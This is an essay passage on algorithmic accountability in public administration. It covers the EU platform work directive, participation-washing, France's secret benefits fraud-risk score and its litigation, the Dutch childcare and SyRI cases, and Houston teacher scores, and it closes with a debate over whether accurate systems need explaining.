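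Couriers' rights also depend on whether they count as employees. Self-employed people have a right to information, but their representatives have no right to consultation under the directive, and the review rights exclude some people who count as business users under another EU law. A platform therefore has fewer obligations if it classifies its couriers as self-employed. The directive counters this by presuming employment where the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Subcontracting also makes these rights harder to use, because the company that employs a courier may not run the app. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, support a ban on subcontracted labour in German food delivery.

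Most of these rights are not yet in force. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write them into national law, but only four met the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. The four were Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

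If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, a courier there generally cannot enforce it against a private company, though the GDPR still applies. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively". The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that don't. Once national laws are in place, data protection authorities will enforce the directive's rules on algorithms where they concern personal data, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's highest limit.

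### Participation for show

An organisation can invite people to take part because it wants their approval rather than their advice. In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing". They pointed out that many people contribute to AI systems without being paid or even knowing it, for instance when they label images to prove that they are human. They also noted that a consultation can extract people's experience while leaving the developer in control. Birhane and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, see promise in participation but warn that organisations can co-opt it, and ask who benefits most.

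The Allegheny County tool, whose users caught many of its errors, has a weaker record on participation. The county reported seeking the community's views at various meetings, six of them devoted to the project, but an outsider cannot tell from the number of meetings whether anyone who attended changed anything. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) compared the official documents with concerns that researchers recorded among affected families in 2019, and found no document that listed those concerns as input the county had received, considered or rejected. The county had introduced the tool in 2016, so the research came too late to influence the original design.

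Defenders of participation accept much of this and propose conditions. Sloane and colleagues want organisations to recognise participation as work, which implies consent and fair pay. IEAI regards participation as a fundamental right and wants it to be rewarding for participants and to have a real impact. *The Right to AI* warns that repeated consultation without tangible results wears people out. Outsiders will find it hard to check these conditions unless the organisation records each objection, its reply and any resulting change. The organisation could also state in advance which findings would make it stop, so that it cannot lower the standard after spending the money.

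Amsterdam met several of these conditions. It explained the model in detail, changed it in response to advice, published much of what it had done and eventually stopped the project. But it did not give the people most affected any power over whether to begin. Their only other option was to withdraw, which the Participation Council did after six months. Birhane and colleagues note that abstaining can be a form of participation. Withdrawing made clear that the city did not have the council's consent, but it also meant that the council was no longer taking part when the first bias results came in.

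## What happens when no adequate explanation is given

Amsterdam explained Smart Check to its Participation Council in detail, but the council had no power to stop it. Oversight can also fail earlier, when an agency never gives affected people reasons they can use, keeps an explanation secret, or releases one only after using the system for years. Official bodies have examined failures of each kind in French family benefits, Dutch childcare benefits, a Dutch fraud-detection system and the scoring of teachers in Houston.

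### A secret score for French families

The Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf) oversees the 101 local offices, known as CAFs, that pay family, housing and low-income benefits in France. Every month its model calculates more than 13 million scores from data on over 32 million people, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), a digital rights group that is suing to stop the scoring. The score estimates the risk that a household has been overpaid by more than €600 in six months. Each office lists its highest-scoring files, and inspectors use the list to decide whom to check. Some people only have to send in documents, but others get a home visit from an inspector, who can look through their papers and question the neighbours.

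La Quadrature du Net asked for the source code so it could run invented households through the model and see which scored highest. Cnaf refused to release the version in use. In December 2022, the commission on access to administrative documents accepted the refusal because the system could uncover fraud. The group received only parts of older versions. In the 2014 version, a recent separation, divorce or bereavement multiplied the odds of an overpayment by 1.85.

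In October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to end the scoring. By their account, Cnaf replied that they had no proof that the current version discriminates, and that it was lawfully withholding that version. In the plaintiffs' brief of December 2025, *Mémoire en réplique*, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh objects that this reasoning would leave them without any effective remedy. France's human rights ombudsperson sided with the plaintiffs on this point, telling the court that it could not require them to describe a model they had no means of seeing.

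### What Cnaf's own study showed

The plaintiffs got better evidence through an ethics committee that Cnaf had set up in 2025. It brought together outside experts, staff and associations that work with benefit recipients, including two of the organisations suing Cnaf. In October 2025 Cnaf gave the committee a statistical study of who got high scores, and the plaintiffs submitted the study to the court. The table shows some of the study's figures for the model that Cnaf used until the end of 2025.

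| Household | Share of all households | Share of the highest 5% of scores | Share of checks triggered by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single parent | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Receives basic income support | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Main claimant unemployed | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| One adult, of foreign nationality | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Receives the allowance for a disabled child | 3.1% | 5.1% | 5.9% |

A single-parent household was therefore about five times as likely as any other household to face a check because of its score.

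In 2024, the model selected roughly 160,000 of the 2.5 million checks that inspectors carried out, or 6.5%. Cnaf's *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) stresses that the model selects fewer than 1% of the files checked. That share is so small because it counts all 31.5 million checks, most of which were automatic comparisons with other agencies' data. If each of the 160,000 checks concerned a different household, about 3.6% of single-parent households had such a check that year, compared with 0.7% of the rest.

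The plaintiffs seem to exaggerate in the other direction when they state in their brief that most of these checks take place on site. The CAFs carried out only 83,196 on-site checks of any kind in 2025, according to Cnaf's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026), so the claim is hard to believe unless the 2024 figures were very different.

La Quadrature du Net describes the study as an admission of discriminatory effects, but Cnaf does not accept that description. At the October meeting, minuted in Cnaf's *Séance du comité d'éthique sur les usages des données, des algorithmes* (2025), a member raised the possibility of indirect discrimination against single parents, where neutral-looking criteria put them at a disadvantage. Cnaf replied that the over-representation was a statistical finding, not a value judgement, and that the model follows the rules of the benefits,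 some of which lead to more mistakes than others. For example, an in-work benefit that changes with earnings gives a parent with irregular pay many chances to report the wrong amount.

The plaintiffs answer that the state made the rules complicated and cannot use the resulting mistakes to justify targeting the people who make them. The shares in the table cannot settle this, because a group that is checked more than others may also have more overpayments. But under French discrimination law, once the plaintiffs show facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to justify the difference. The ombudsperson concluded that Cnaf had not done so. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Mémoire en observations*, Cnaf told the court in January 2026 that the study its own statistics department had produced was neither reliable nor significant.

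The committee did get some useful reasons from Cnaf. When members asked why the model was designed to detect only overpayments, Cnaf explained that recipients or the CAFs eventually correct 90% of the errors that leave people with too little, but only 40% of those that give them too much. Members could examine and dispute that argument, but they could not delay the new model, which Cnaf introduced three months later even though its study had found much the same groups over-represented.

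### Publication, but of a different model

Cnaf published the source code of the new model on 15 January 2026. Cnaf kept logistic regression, partly because it is easy to read. The model does not use nationality, gender or address as inputs, and Cnaf dropped data on behaviour, such as how often someone logs in to their account. That month the coalition announced that ten more organisations had joined, including the trade union CGT, for a total of 25.

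The published weights multiply the odds of an overpayment, which are the chance of one divided by the chance of none. In the part of the model that covers periods before France introduced pre-filled income declarations, an in-work benefit above €250 a month multiplies the odds by 2.7, a child over 19 by 1.5 and a partner without work by 1.3. A household with all three has 2.7 × 1.5 × 1.3 = 5.3 times the odds of an otherwise identical household with none. If the household with none has a 5% risk of an overpayment, the household with all three has a risk of about 22%.

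Within fifteen days of the publication of the new model's code, the plaintiffs filed a brief that examined its weights one by one. They had spent years working from versions from 2010 and 2014. But the lawsuit was originally about the previous model, and Cnaf had still not released that model's code at the end of January 2026. Five days after publishing the new code, Cnaf defended the secrecy of "the current version" in court without mentioning the publication. Households that inspectors had visited because of the previous model's score still could not find out how Cnaf had calculated it.

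The parties also disagree about whether the score counts as a decision, which matters because Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions. Cnaf points out that inspectors choose whom to check. Notes of an ethics working group from November 2025, Cnaf (2025), give this some support. They report that 37% of the files with scores of 0.9 or more went unchecked for a year. The group still warned of a real risk that a court would treat the score as decisive, as the EU's Court of Justice had done with credit scores. The plaintiffs quote another passage from the notes, which says inspectors check nearly all the files in the top 1%.

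The plaintiffs expected a hearing in spring 2026, but the Conseil d'État does not appear to have published a ruling on the discrimination claim by early December. Cnaf was still using the new model in April 2026. That month Défenseur des droits (2026), the ombudsperson's office, said that the social security system had been late in telling people about its algorithms and that some branches had done so incompletely.

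### Dutch parents who could not find out what was wrong

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay their childcare benefits. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), concluded that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law and also blamed ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month.

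The Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out risky applications for childcare benefits. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had taken into account whether the applicant was a Dutch national, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who reviewed high-scoring applications got no information about why those applications had scored high, so they had to look for a problem without knowing whether there was one.

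Parents were no better informed, and many could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong or which document was missing. When they sent in files of receipts, they received another demand. The authority had not worked out a specific reason to give them, so there was no finished explanation to withhold.

The financial ruin came largely from a rule that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the entire benefit. Someone who had received €12,000 and could not account for €300 might have to repay all of it. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until October 2019. Investigators also cut off all the parents who used a suspected childminding agency, so the model was only one of the ways families came under suspicion.

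### A court that could not check the state's claims

SyRI, another Dutch system, combined government records, such as those on work, benefits, taxes and debts, to identify people who might be committing fraud. The state used it in a few poor neighbourhoods without telling residents that the system had processed their data or produced a risk report about them. The state also refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people could then change their behaviour to avoid detection.

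Civil rights organisations sued, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The plaintiffs suspected that SyRI used machine learning on a large scale, while the state described a much simpler system. The court wrote that it could not tell who was right, because the state had not revealed the model or its indicators.

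The judges ruled against the SyRI legislation because it was not transparent and verifiable enough to justify so large an intrusion into people's lives. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, but they saw a risk that it would, given where the state had used it, and no way for anyone to check. The state did not appeal. Secrecy helped the plaintiffs win this case in The Hague, although it made the French plaintiffs' case harder to prove.

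### Scores that teachers had to take on trust

The school district in Houston, Texas, rated teachers partly by how much their pupils' test results had improved compared with a statistical prediction, and could dismiss those with low ratings. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. Teachers received their scores and a general description of the method, but they could not repeat the calculation from these.

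Their union sued, claiming that the district was denying teachers due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. In May 2017 a federal court allowed that claim to go to trial. The court accepted that anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and a teacher had no way to find out. Mistakes were also difficult to correct because each score depended on those of other teachers. The company would have had to rerun the whole analysis, which might have changed everyone else's score.

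The court rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use at all, holding that even a crude measure can be a rational way to pursue better teaching. The teachers therefore did not have to show that the method was bad, or that any particular score was wrong, to challenge a dismissal based on scores that nobody could verify. The case settled before trial that October, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable.

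### Separating secrecy from bad rules and bad data

We can judge how much of this harm came from missing explanations by asking what would have been different if everyone concerned had received a full and accurate explanation from the start. The table also includes Idaho's Medicaid formula, where the plaintiffs in *K.W. v. Armstrong* eventually overcame the claim of trade secrecy. They found that the state had built the formula on unreliable records, and in 2016 a federal court ruled that the formula violated due process.

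| Case | How the explanation failed | What a full explanation could have changed | What it would have left in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| French benefits score | Secret for years, then published for a newer model | Outsiders could have tested the model while it was in use | The decision to look for overpayments where the rules are complicated |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Parents and reviewers got no specific reasons | Parents could have sent the missing document or disputed the suspicion | Repayment of the full benefit for a small gap |
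| SyRI | The state withheld the model and did not notify people | Residents and judges could have checked for bias | The pooling of records on whole neighbourhoods |
| Houston teachers | Trade secret | Teachers could have found errors in their scores | The use of test results to judge teaching |
| Idaho Medicaid | Trade secret | Recipients could have exposed the bad data earlier | The state's slowness in replacing the formula |

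Secrecy itself did the most harm in Houston. A teacher who lost a job because of a typing mistake would have had a good chance of keeping it if the calculation had been open. In Idaho, bad data caused the harm and secrecy prolonged it.

The Dutch childcare scandal is the hardest to classify. Specific reasons would have saved the parents who had the right receipt, but not those who really had failed to pay €300. The authority could have explained its decision clearly to the latter and still taken €12,000. Published reasons might have made the rule look indefensible sooner, though the courts knew the rule and upheld it for years. An explanation can expose a bad rule, but the rule will change only if someone with the power to change it agrees that it is bad.

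### Whether an accurate system needs explaining

Some argue that a system with good data, sensible rules and an excellent record can be acceptable even if nobody can explain how it works. In 2020 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton asked people to imagine that they had cancer and had to choose between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. Would they want the AI surgeon to be illegal? The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that careful tests of a system's results are a better safeguard than an explanation. He notes that doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, while some treatments with a convincing theory behind them turned out to be useless or harmful.

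This is persuasive for surgery because the patient and the surgeon want the same thing and a hospital can count the cures. The parties to the French case disagree about what counts as success. Cnaf considers a check successful if it finds more than €600. A single mother would also consider the visits that found nothing. A more accurate model would reduce those visits, but it could not determine how many are acceptable or who should bear them. In the Netherlands, a model that perfectly predicted which parents lacked a receipt would have subjected even more families to a ruinous rule.

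Results can also count in favour of explanations. What matters to applicants is how many mistakes remain after people have had a chance to correct them. Suppose an opaque model wrongly refuses 100 of a bank's applicants, none of whom can show the mistake, while a readable model wrongly refuses 150, of whom a share f get the refusal reversed. The readable model leaves fewer people wrongly refused if

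150 × (1 − f) < 100

which means that f must be more than a third. This is a demanding condition. A bank whose appeals process loses a fifth of people at each of five steps would just miss it. The outcome-based case for explainability therefore depends on a working appeals process as well as a readable model. A bank with no such process should probably prefer the more accurate model, if fewer wrong refusals are all that it cares about.

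An accuracy figure can also go out of date. In March 2025 France began automatically filling in the income declarations for two of its main benefits, and a year later recipients were confirming 96% of them unchanged. A model that had learned from people's mistakes in those declarations could no longer be trusted to find the same risks, and Cnaf built a second one for the new system. Engineers who have only an accuracy figure, and don't know which inputs the model relies on, can't anticipate such a problem and must wait for the results to get worse.

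People have a reason to want explanations even when decisions are correct, according to the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. Her paper *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. Someone who knows the rules beforehand can plan around them, and can later judge whether the institution followed them and whether they are defensible. A Houston teacher with a correct low score would still want to know how to raise it. A mother has an interest in knowing why an inspector came to her home, even if the inspection finds nothing.

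People's interest in an explanation has to compete with their other interests, and a cancer patient may gladly give one up for a better chance of survival. The citizens' juries in Manchester were similarly more willing to give up explanations in medicine than in other uses. It is also unclear how well people can advocate for themselves with the information they get. Few households could do much with a table of odds, but La Quadrature du Net and its lawyer used one within days. Vredenburgh's argument may often support a duty to explain to organisations that represent people, as well as to each person.

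Human decisions are opaque too. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues warn against holding algorithms to a higher standard than people, whose accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable. French benefit checks are an example. La Quadrature du Net (2026) announced a separate lawsuit in November over checks that the CAFs carry out at the request of the police. It says there are several thousand of these a year, and that the police can request one because they suspect someone, without giving any justification. Abolishing the score would not affect these checks. Cnaf also told its ethics committee that without the model, inspectors might select files by their own, possibly biased, criteria.

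The comparison is a good reason to demand explanations from the police and inspectors as well, which is roughly what the new lawsuit does, but it is a weak excuse for keeping the model secret. An inspector's prejudice affects only the files that inspector handles, while a badly chosen weight affects 13 million households every month. The model is also much easier to test. Anyone with the code can change "separated" to "married", rerun the model and see how the score changes, but an inspector asked whether they would have visited a married woman can only guess.
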